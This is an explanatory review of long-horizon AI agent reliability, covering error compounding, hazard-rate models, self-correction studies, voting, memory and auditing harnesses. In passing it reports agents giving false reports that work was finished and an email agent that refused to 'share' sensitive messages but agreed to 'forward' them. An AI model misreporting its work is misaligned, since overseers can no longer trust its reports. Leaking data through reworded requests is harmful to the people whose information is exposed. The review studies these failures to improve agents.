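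The post's author replied that a model might need to learn only how to correct small deviations before they grew. Human writing might also reveal enough about how people think for a model to pick up the method behind the text, though the post calls this idea speculative. A remedy that did not depend on it had been known since 2011, when Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published DAgger, a method in which the program acts for itself and an expert then labels what it should have done in the situations it reached. If the expert can recover from a single mistake with little further error, the total error grows only in proportion to the task's length.

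Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without the expert, because during training the model has to deal with the results of its own actions. This may explain why Sinha and colleagues found that planted errors did not affect the Qwen3 models trained this way, though other explanations are possible.

Later theory also weakened the original result. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra studied programs that learn from recordings alone by minimising logarithmic loss, the measure of error that developers use to train language models to predict text. They showed that the number of recordings such a program needs does not have to grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward is bounded and the set of strategies it chooses among is not too complex. The square law is therefore a worst case that some learners can avoid.

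### The same steps in a longer task

The error rate may also depend on the length of the whole task, even at the early steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. At each step, the model multiplied its last result by a number from one list and added a number from another. A 24-step task consisted of the first 24 steps of a 48-step task. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length.

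The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued for another 24 steps. Three further experiments, each with new problems, gave the same kind of result. One of them used a model from a different family, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao lengthened its task from 48 steps to 96, its success rate on the first 48 fell by 31.5 percentage points.

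The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens, far fewer than researchers usually study when they test the effects of long text. The model also wrote more when the lists were longer, so it is unclear whether it had trouble finding the right number or made mistakes in its longer reasoning.

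The error rate also rose during the task. If it had been constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right, but in the first experiment it was about 50 percentage points lower, averaged over the problems. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. Splitting long work into shorter tasks may therefore help, but an agent would need some way to know that the result it started from was correct.

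These were small models doing arithmetic without tools. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied over 3,100 runs by agents using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. As the tasks grew, planning and memory errors made up a larger share of the failures. Some simulated robots could reliably move one block but failed completely once a task needed three steps in sequence, while web agents could handle three or more. A single success rate per step would not describe these agents well, because both the rate and the type of error change with the task.

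### The half-life model

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, which makes *p* hard to measure outside such experiments. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, avoided the problem by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human work is the same however far it has got. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life.

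On this model, an agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice and finish a two-day task. The model also makes the testable prediction that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

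Ord found that this curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. From that, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15.

The fit is worse for GPT-5. METR first put its 50% horizon at 137 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25. This gap is not enough to reject the model, because both estimates are very uncertain. According to *tdko's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes 44, and the interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 to 4.5 hours. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's original tasks took people between one and four hours. When METR (2026) revised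 its task set in January, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%.

The more serious difficulty is that the half-life model's errors tend to run in the same direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard rate, would make them about three times shorter. Agents therefore fail at short tasks more often than the half-life model predicts from their performance on long ones.

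### Whether the hazard falls during a task

In February 2026, Ord dropped his assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of surviving to time *t* as exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*), where λ sets the scale and *k* the shape. The hazard rate is constant when *k* is 1, as in Ord's earlier curve, and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. The estimate of *k* was below 1 for every AI model, and typically about 0.6.

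With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that gives 21 minutes, which is much closer to METR's 25 than the half-life model's 44. For people attempting the same tasks, *k* was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Better models had a lower hazard throughout, but *k* hardly changed from one generation to the next.

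This curve could mean that agents become more reliable as they settle into a task, the opposite of errors compounding. But a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if no agent became more reliable, as Ord had noted in a footnote to the original paper.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 320 minutes, and half are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes. The hazard rate is constant within each task. Across all the tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is about 60 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 13 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, which is in the range METR found. At four hours it succeeds 30% of the time, whereas a single half-life of 60 minutes would give 6%. The pooled hazard rate falls because the hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and nearly all the successes at four hours are on easy tasks.

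Zhao proved that no curve like METR's, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that stays constant or even rises within each task. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and varied only the difficulty. Fitting a Weibull curve to the results gave a *k* of 0.53, which looks like a hazard that declines even more steeply than the one in the real data.

Running an agent on the same task more than once provides some of the missing information. If the hazard within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task. If agents are most likely to fail near the start, the two short runs should be harder, because they involve two starts. If the hazard rises as a task goes on, the long run should be harder.

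Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's published runs and found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release of the data, the results pointed to a rising hazard for each of the five strongest models. The evidence in the newer release was weaker. Three of the five models that could be tested showed a rising hazard when Zhao used only pairs of runs from separate batches, which guards against faults shared by runs launched together. None of the ten strongest models clearly showed a rising hazard when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people rather than estimated the time needed.

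Even the stronger results could arise because longer tasks are harder from the start, rather than because agents get worse as they work. The results show a rising hazard only if the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and the arithmetic experiments found that the early steps of a longer task can be harder. METR's data record only whether each run succeeded, so they usually cannot distinguish between these explanations.

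The pooled curve is still useful for deciding how far to trust an agent. An agent known to have made no serious mistake in the first hour is probably working on one of the easier tasks, so it has a better chance in the second hour than a constant hazard would suggest. But the curve is a poor guide to very high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and the one METR uses fit the existing data about equally well, yet the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Many jobs need at least 99% reliability, and there are too few results to tell which curve is right.

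## Noticing mistakes and undoing them

People make mistakes throughout a long project and still finish it, because they notice and fix most of them. An agent that could do the same would finish much longer tasks than its error rate suggests under the compounding argument, which assumes that every mistake is fatal.

An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong has a 50% horizon of 69 steps if any error ruins the task. If it repairs 90% of its errors in time, only 0.1% of its steps leave an unrepaired error, and its 50% horizon rises to 693 steps. In general, an agent that has an error rate *e* and repairs a share *r* of its errors has a 50% horizon of about 0.693/(*e*(1 − *r*)) steps. These figures don't count the extra steps that repairs take.

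To recover from an error, an agent has to do four things:

1. Detect that something has gone wrong.
2. Find the cause.
3. Undo the effects.
4. Change course, so that it does not make the same mistake again.

If each of these works 90% of the time, the agent repairs only 66% of its errors, and its 50% horizon is about 200 steps. To repair 90%, it would have to succeed at each part about 97% of the time. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly divides self-correction in models that answer questions into detecting, locating and correcting an error. Such a model can fix a mistake by writing a new answer, but an agent may already have overwritten a file or sent an email.

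An agent can get partway through this list and stop. In one run that Wang and colleagues reproduce, an agent tried to open a website's homepage and got an error page. It correctly described the error, then requested the same address twice more. Another agent was counting how often the word "error" appeared in some log files. It noticed that its results file had eight lines instead of the expected seven and looked inside to find out why. Then it stopped investigating and counted the files in an unrelated folder.

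Checking can also do harm if the agent changes steps that were right. Suppose the agent above still repairs 90% of its errors but also spoils 1% of its correct steps. About 1.1% of its steps now end up wrong, slightly more than if it had never checked, and its 50% horizon is 63 steps. A more accurate agent has more correct steps that checking could spoil, so a good agent needs a very low rate of false alarms.

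### The dispute of 2023

In the same month that Auto-GPT appeared, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reflexion* that agents could improve a great deal by criticising themselves. Their agent attempted a task, and an evaluator judged the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and what to do differently. The harness then reset the task, and the agent tried again with up to three past reflections in its prompt.

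The Reflexion paper tested this on 134 of ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. In a common failure, the agent believed it was holding an object it had never picked up, and carried on for many steps without tracing the problem back to that mistake. With reflections, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that started again after each failure without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Reflexion solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

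That October, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again, without any outside information. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Rewording the review request did not help. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

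Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction on some of the same tests. Huang and colleagues found that those researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang's team reproduced the gains by doing the same, but the gains vanished when the models had to decide for themselves when to stop.

| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds without help | Using the correct answers to decide when to stop |
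|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

If revision stops as soon as the answer is right, a model can never change a right answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions like those in CommonSenseQA, even random guesses would raise the score under this rule. The rule also requires someone to know the correct answers already, and that person would have little need for the model.

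The same disagreement came up in forecasts of when AI could do most remote work. In a written debate that Habryka published as *AI Timelines* in 2023, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy worried about adversarial robustness, meaning how well models cope with misleading or unusual inputs. Cotra compared the models to the vision systems of self-driving cars, which had seemed good enough years earlier except in rare situations, and then needed a lot more work. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, replied that agents could make errors as long as they could "notice and recover from them" often enough for a large society of agents to make progress.

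This requirement is weaker than it may seem, because one agent could catch another's mistakes. But Kokotajlo offered no evidence that models could catch mistakes, and the results of Huang and colleagues suggested that a model could not catch its own just by rereading its work.

### What an outside check adds

The two sets of results are compatible, because Reflexion's agents received information from outside. ALFWorld's simulator signalled when a task was complete. The researchers also wrote a rule that flagged an attempt as a failure if the agent took more than 30 actions, or repeated an action more than three times with the same result. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the harness checked each answer against the correct one and gave the agent the result. For programming, the model wrote its own tests, which might be wrong, but running them still gave the model new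 information.

Models in 2023 were therefore poor at judging whether their work was right, but could often improve it once something else had shown it was wrong. Undoing mistakes is one of the four parts of recovery, but Reflexion's agents never had to do it because the harness reset the simulation after each failed attempt.

Programmers and mathematicians already have many outside checks. A compiler, which translates a program into a form a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Tests can catch code that runs but gives wrong results. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. These checks don't rely on the model to judge its own work, so errors are much easier to detect. But a compiler will accept a program that does the wrong thing, tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and a proof checker does not check whether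 the theorem is the one the user wanted.

Much other work has no such checks, but a second agent can sometimes provide one. *LongHorizon-Harness* describes a system in which a manager sets a small task with criteria for success, an executor does it, and an auditor inspects the result. The auditor looks at the actual files, windows and logs, which it can view but not change. It does not see the executor's reasoning. The manager counts a task as done only after the auditor confirms it.

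With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, this raised the success rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The auditor was no more capable than the executor, so much of its value probably came from checking what had happened. But the system also gave each small task a fresh context window and kept a separate record of progress, and the experiments do not show how much each change contributed. Not every kind of task benefited, since an auditor can reject a wrong answer but cannot supply a skill that the model lacks. The system used 2.3 times as many tokens as the ordinary harness on WeaveBench, but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench.

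### How well newer models correct themselves

Outside checks are not always available, so it still matters whether models can correct their own mistakes without them. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. The models answered questions on reading, mathematics and cause and effect, then revised their answers with no new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test.

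The result depended heavily on how good the first answers were. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, got only 17.4% of GSM8K right at first and 43.0% after revising. It fixed 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones, which were 19% of the few it had. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 right answers out of 1,319. It fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers (27%) and spoiled only 31 of its right ones (2.5%), yet it ended up slightly less accurate. Many of its attempts hit a length limit before it had finished reasoning, so it might do better with a higher limit. Zhang also compared five ways of asking for a revision on a reading test. All five lowered average accuracy, and pressing the models harder to change their answers did more harm than good.

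A model may leave an error uncorrected because it cannot recognize the error or because it does not check for it. To distinguish these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning were, on average, 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake was in their own reply. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was 41.4%. The models therefore often had the knowledge to fix the mistake but did not use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake closed 89.3% of the gap in the open models.

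Tsui attributes the gap largely to training data. The example answers that developers use to train ordinary models contain almost no self-corrections, presumably because people leave out their false starts when they write up an answer. Examples generated by reasoning models typically contain dozens of words such as "Wait" and "However". Further training on just 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced the gap by 76%.

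However, these were planted mistakes, some as obvious as getting 1 + 1 wrong. Real mistakes were much harder to catch. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Reminding the models to check again would probably help little with the rest. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that when an error comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, the model's own criticism cannot reveal what is missing.

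Reasoning models seem to check themselves in a way that ordinary models do not. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible problem, such as a contradiction, from those in which a model doubts an earlier step before any problem is visible. Reasoning models regularly made the second kind of correction, while ordinary models almost never did. But the researchers counted only cases in which a model left a wrong path and reached the right answer, so their figures do not show how often doubt led a model away from a correct path.

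Better models may also have more trouble fixing the errors they still make. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. It suggests that weaker models make more shallow mistakes, while stronger models make errors deeper in their reasoning. If so, the repair rate may fall along with the error rate, and the horizon would then grow less than the formula predicts. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be better at correcting themselves.

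### Voting and the million-step puzzle

Another approach is to do each step several times and take the most common answer. This only requires a model to make different mistakes each time, not to recognise them. Huang and colleagues had already found that it worked better than having copies of a model debate one another. With nine responses per question, GPT-3.5 got 88.2% of GSM8K right by majority vote and 83.0% by debate.

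*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took voting much further. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model without special training in reasoning.

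MAKER prompted the model separately for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated the prompt until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then used the resulting position in the prompt for the next move. The prompts left out the long history of earlier moves, so the context window contained no old mistakes for the model to imitate. This may be why voting helped much more here than in the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues, where it helped only slightly.

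Suppose the model gets a move right with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If the winner has to be *k* votes ahead, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). Without voting, a model that is 99% accurate per call has effectively no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. With a required lead of three votes, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is 34%, and with a lead of four it is 99%. GPT-4.1 mini was more than 99% accurate, so a lead of three was enough. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

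Voting depends on the right answer being more common than any wrong one at every step. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time at one move, and the right one otherwise. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. With a lead of ten, it wins less than 2% of the time, because requiring a larger lead makes the more common answer more likely to win. One such move in a million would probably ruin the whole solution.

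Meyerson and colleagues saw mild signs of this problem. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves, but this happened more often. One move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. They reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since these often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. That would not catch a mistake stated confidently in a short, correctly formatted answer. Using different models might catch it, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

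Few real tasks have the features that made the puzzle suitable. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out what to do. The position of the 20 disks contained all the information needed for the next call, whereas a programmer halfway through a repair may need to remember a great deal. Each move also had one correct answer, which made votes easy to count, but two good paragraphs or two good repairs to a program will almost never match word for word.

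MAKER soon becomes impractical if the task is split into larger pieces. At 99% accuracy per move, a model asked for 1,000 moves at once gets them all right about 0.004% of the time, so MAKER would need an enormous number of attempts to collect a few matching answers. Meyerson and colleagues have tried letting models divide a problem themselves and vote on the division, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided finely enough.

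They also concede that a short ordinary program could solve the Towers of Hanoi. Even so, the result shows that a system built from unreliable language model calls does not have to break down on a long task. The system's reliability came from the harness, which caught errors before the next step could build on them.

### Mistakes that recovery cannot reach

Agents cannot undo some actions. Wang and colleagues describe an incident from another group's study of OpenClaw, an agent system that handled email. The agent refused to "share" messages containing sensitive information but agreed to "forward" them. Even if it had recognised the mistake a moment later, it could not have undone the disclosure.

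*LongHorizon-Harness* reports a less dramatic loss in a task that involved repairing a broken spreadsheet formula and taking screenshots before and after. The ordinary agent changed the spreadsheet before it had taken all the "before" screenshots, and would have needed a copy of the original to take the rest. Actions like this have to be checked before the agent takes them. A harness can save a copy, make the agent work on a duplicate, or ask a person for permission, as the manager in *LongHorizon-Harness* can. Each precaution takes time, and frequent requests for permission defeat the purpose of letting an agent work alone.

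Other mistakes pass every check in place. In database tests by Wang and colleagues, the harness ran each query the agent wrote and had the agent revise any that failed. One task asked for several facts about the high schools in a Californian county, including enrolment, test scores and the largest school. The agent instead wrote a single query that counted the schools with many poor pupils. A query like this can run without error, so a check for failed queries would miss the mistake.

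A false report that the work is finished is especially damaging because, in the usual loop, it ends the job before the agent can recover. One of Wang and colleagues' agents had saved a list of files to disk. The command printed nothing, as is normal when the output goes to a file, but the agent took this to mean that there were no files and gave its final answer as zero. In an example from *LongHorizon-Harness*, an agent had to apply heading styles to a document using the tools of LibreOffice, a word processor. It edited the document's underlying code instead, saw that the headings looked right, and stopped. This attempt scored 0 out of 1, while a second attempt with the same model and the auditor in place scored 0.89. The developers chose these cases to illustrate the value of their system, so the cases do not show how common false reports are.

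### Why agents failed in the HORIZON tests

HORIZON, the benchmark Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, gives a broader picture of what goes wrong. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet failed 1,995 of their 3,132 attempts at its tasks. A language model read each failed run and assigned it one of seven causes. On a sample of 40 runs, the model agreed with a human expert more closely than two experts agreed with each other.

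| Type of task | Failed runs | Planning errors | Other common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% | Environment (11.3%), limited memory (6.2%) |
| Operating systems | 1,282 | 36.7% | Instructions (25.9%), environment (17.3%), limited memory (15.1%) |
| Databases | 53 | 79.3% | False assumptions (7.5%) |
| Simulated robots | 78 | 94.9% | All others together (5.1%) |

Planning failures include choosing the wrong action as well as making a bad plan. Environment failures include unexpected changes as well as the agent not noticing that its own action hadn't worked. Claude 4 Sonnet was particularly prone to environment failures, which made up 32.5% of its total. Limited memory accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures, compared with 2.2% of Claude's.

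The exact percentages are uncertain because the published figures are not fully consistent. Planning errors make up 51% of all failures when added up across task types, but 57% when added up across the two models. Memory problems and false assumptions account for 27.5% of failures in one chart, but the breakdown by model implies about 15%.

One of the seven causes was an accumulation of earlier errors, which should be common if the compounding argument is right. The judge chose it for only 0.1% of the failures on operating systems and for none elsewhere. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the labelling rules favour the immediate cause at the point where a run went off course. If an agent makes a bad plan and spends 50 steps following it, the label is likely to be "planning error". The study also covers only the causes of failed runs and does not count mistakes that agents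 made and then repaired, so it can't be used to estimate the repair rate in the formula.

The robot tasks come close to showing what happens when an agent cannot recover from mistakes at all. The agent had to write out every movement in advance, and the simulator then carried out the whole list without sending anything back. If the gripper missed a block on the second movement, the agent could not find out. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 7% on the longest.

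## Remembering the task over hours and days

As someone works on a project for a week, they build up a memory of what they have tried, what a colleague wanted changed and which parts are still missing. In 2023 the programmer Steve Newman argued that language models had no equivalent of this kind of memory. Partly for that reason, he thought it highly unlikely that AI could take over almost all remote work within four years. His test case was a software project that would take a skilled person a week.

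Newman gave the full argument in *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, a post on his blog, Second Thoughts. A model's general knowledge is in its parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, so it can't store what it learns about a project there. The context windows of the time were small, and a model could not edit or delete what was in them. That left outside storage, such as the vector database in Auto-GPT, which Newman considered far too simple. If a chatbot saves its whole conversation in such a database and has to keep a to-do list, it can mark a task as done only by adding a second note. Both notes stay permanently, so the finished tasks eventually crowd out the open ones.

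Newman also doubted that a search could find the right memory. In his example, your cable box has died and a technician is coming tomorrow afternoon. You remember that the last technician had trouble parking, so you ask your wife to take the car to work and leave the space free. You would never have thought to look up parking, and a database search for earlier visits might just as easily return the last technician's name.

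He granted that a model could in principle keep its to-do list in an ordinary database, using commands to add and remove items. But the model would have to learn when to use those commands in every kind of work, and he thought this would take a major advance in training. He concluded that long-term memory had to become part of the network itself, and that this would require at least one breakthrough.

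Daniel Kokotajlo, whose debate with Ajeya Cotra had prompted some of Newman's comments, agreed that AI could not do such work without long-term memory. But he thought progress was already being made, and retrieval from stored notes might work well enough after a few years of tinkering. Newman expected such workarounds to fail on a week-long project. They reminded him of older, hand-written AI software, which was too rigid to cope with messy real situations.

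### When the context window fills up

Models have trouble with long texts well before the text fills their context window. Second Thoughts quotes *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper which found that models used information much better when it came at the beginning or end of a long text than when it came in the middle. In an agent's context window, the instructions are usually at the beginning and the latest results at the end, while the agent's earlier decisions and the reasons for them are in the middle. *LongHorizon-Harness* lists "context rot" among the main obstacles to long tasks, and notes that performance can drop sharply once the text takes up more than a certain share of the window.

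When the window is full, the harness has to remove some of the text. It can summarise the history (engineers call this compaction), drop the oldest text, or delete bulky tool results that the agent has already used. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that these are all irreversible decisions about what to keep, and that it is difficult to know what later steps will need. For example, a summary might record that a repair failed but omit the error message that the agent would need forty steps later to identify the real fault.

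The losses also add up, because each summary is based on the last one. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

Anthropic's remedy is to store a complete log of the job outside the context window. The harness can still summarise, but the agent can retrieve any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular change, and so recover details that a summary leaves out. This does not solve Newman's parking problem, because the agent still needs a reason to look in the log.

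A nearly full window can also change how an agent behaves. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early when, by its own estimate, it was nearing its limit, a habit sometimes called "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, so they had to clear the window completely and start a fresh agent with a written handover from the previous one. When they ran the same harness with the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, the habit was gone and the resets were no longer useful.

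### One job over many sessions

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* described a way to work through a job much too long for one context window. One of the test jobs was to build a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website.

In the first session, an "initializer" agent sets up the project without writing any of the website's code. It turns the short request into a list of features, with more than 200 entries for this job according to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*, and marks every feature as failing. It also creates a progress file, a script that starts the website, and a Git repository, which records each saved version of the project's files.

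Every later session starts with an empty context window. The new agent reads the progress file and the Git history to find out what earlier agents did, then runs the script to get the website working. It takes one feature from the list, builds it, and tests it by clicking through the site in a browser as a user would. If the feature works, the agent marks it as passing, saves the new version in Git and updates the progress file for the next session. If a change breaks something that used to work, Git can restore the last good version.

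This routine avoids several of the difficulties Newman described without a new kind of network. The to-do list is a file the agent can edit. The agent does not have to think of checking it, because it is instructed to do so at the start of every session. The long list of failing features also makes it harder for the agent to declare a half-built website finished.

But the files are only as reliable as what the agents write in them. A speaker at the AI Engineer conference said the team stored the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it than a list in ordinary text, though nothing prevented them from doing so. The browser tool used for testing also could not easily detect pop-up alerts, so an agent could have marked a feature as passing when a user would have seen it fail, and the next session would have started from a false record.

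Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic developed the design further in 2026. A planner expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification, a generator built one feature at a time, and an evaluator tested each stage. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 working alone took 20 minutes and cost $9, but nothing in the games it produced responded to the controls. The full harness took six hours and cost $200. Its games were playable, although Rajasekaran got stuck behind a wall too high to jump.

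With Claude Opus 4.6, he no longer needed to split the work into stages. The generator worked coherently on a music production program for more than two hours, with automatic compaction as its only memory aid. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still caught serious omissions, such as a recording button that did not record anything. In this work, the parts of the harness that made up for poor memory became unnecessary sooner than the parts that checked the result. This evidence comes from one engineer who used his own company's models on a few projects and judged most of the results by eye.

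### A record that the worker cannot change

The agents in Anthropic's first design wrote their own progress notes. In August 2026, a team at Alibaba published *LongHorizon-Harness*, a stricter system in which an auditor inspects each small task before a manager counts it as done.

The manager keeps a record of the job's requirements, the files produced so far and any facts that later steps will need. It marks each entry as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted, and links it to the audit that supports it. The manager cannot see or operate the computer, so it relies entirely on this record. Each executor gets up to 30 minutes for its small task. The harness then deletes the executor's whole history, and the next executor starts from the record, the original request and any relevant audits. A job can run for up to 25 rounds without any executor having to remember more than half an hour of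 work.

In one of the team's examples, the agent had to examine a video call's network traffic. In the ordinary harness, it recognised that a dialog box had stopped responding, but this observation was buried in a growing history, and the agent went back to the same box for more than 400 steps. It scored 0.59 out of 1. In the new harness, the record listed the failed attempt and the evidence still missing. Later executors went straight to the missing evidence, and the score rose to 0.92.

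The team also used OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 desktop tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. Qwen 3.7-Plus completed nine tasks in the new harness, up from three in the benchmark's official results. On a subset of 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed twelve, up from seven. These comparisons favor the new harness because its agents could use the command line as well as the screen, while agents in the official runs used for comparison took one screen action at a time. The large gain on WeaveBench is better evidence because both harnesses used the same tools there.

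A good record can make up for some weakness in the model. On 17 tasks involving games, Qwen 3.7-Plus averaged 0.73 in the new harness, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.7 in the ordinary one (0.68), but Qwen used three times as many tokens as in the ordinary one. Opus also improved in the new harness, to 0.81, and used a third fewer tokens, probably because it needed fewer repeat attempts.

### Running a vending machine

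Most of these jobs last a few hours. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests much longer ones by having agents run a vending machine for months of simulated time. Each part of the work is easy, so failures should mainly come from an agent's inability to keep acting sensibly over a long period.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It searches the web for wholesalers and orders goods from them by email, and another model writes the replies. A second agent stands in for a human helper, stocking the machine, setting prices and collecting the cash. Sales depend on price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

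The harness showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. To compensate, the agent had a notepad, a store for labelled facts and a vector database, with no set limit on how much it could save. Most models had five runs. The table gives the results for some of the models and for one person who did the same job for five hours.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped (average) | Day the 30,000 tokens filled up (average) |
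|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, beat the person by a wide margin on average, but sold nothing in its worst run. In its best run, it kept track of stock and average daily sales, and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the person never noticed.

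The bad runs usually began when the agent tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods did not arrive until later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent treated it as a crisis.

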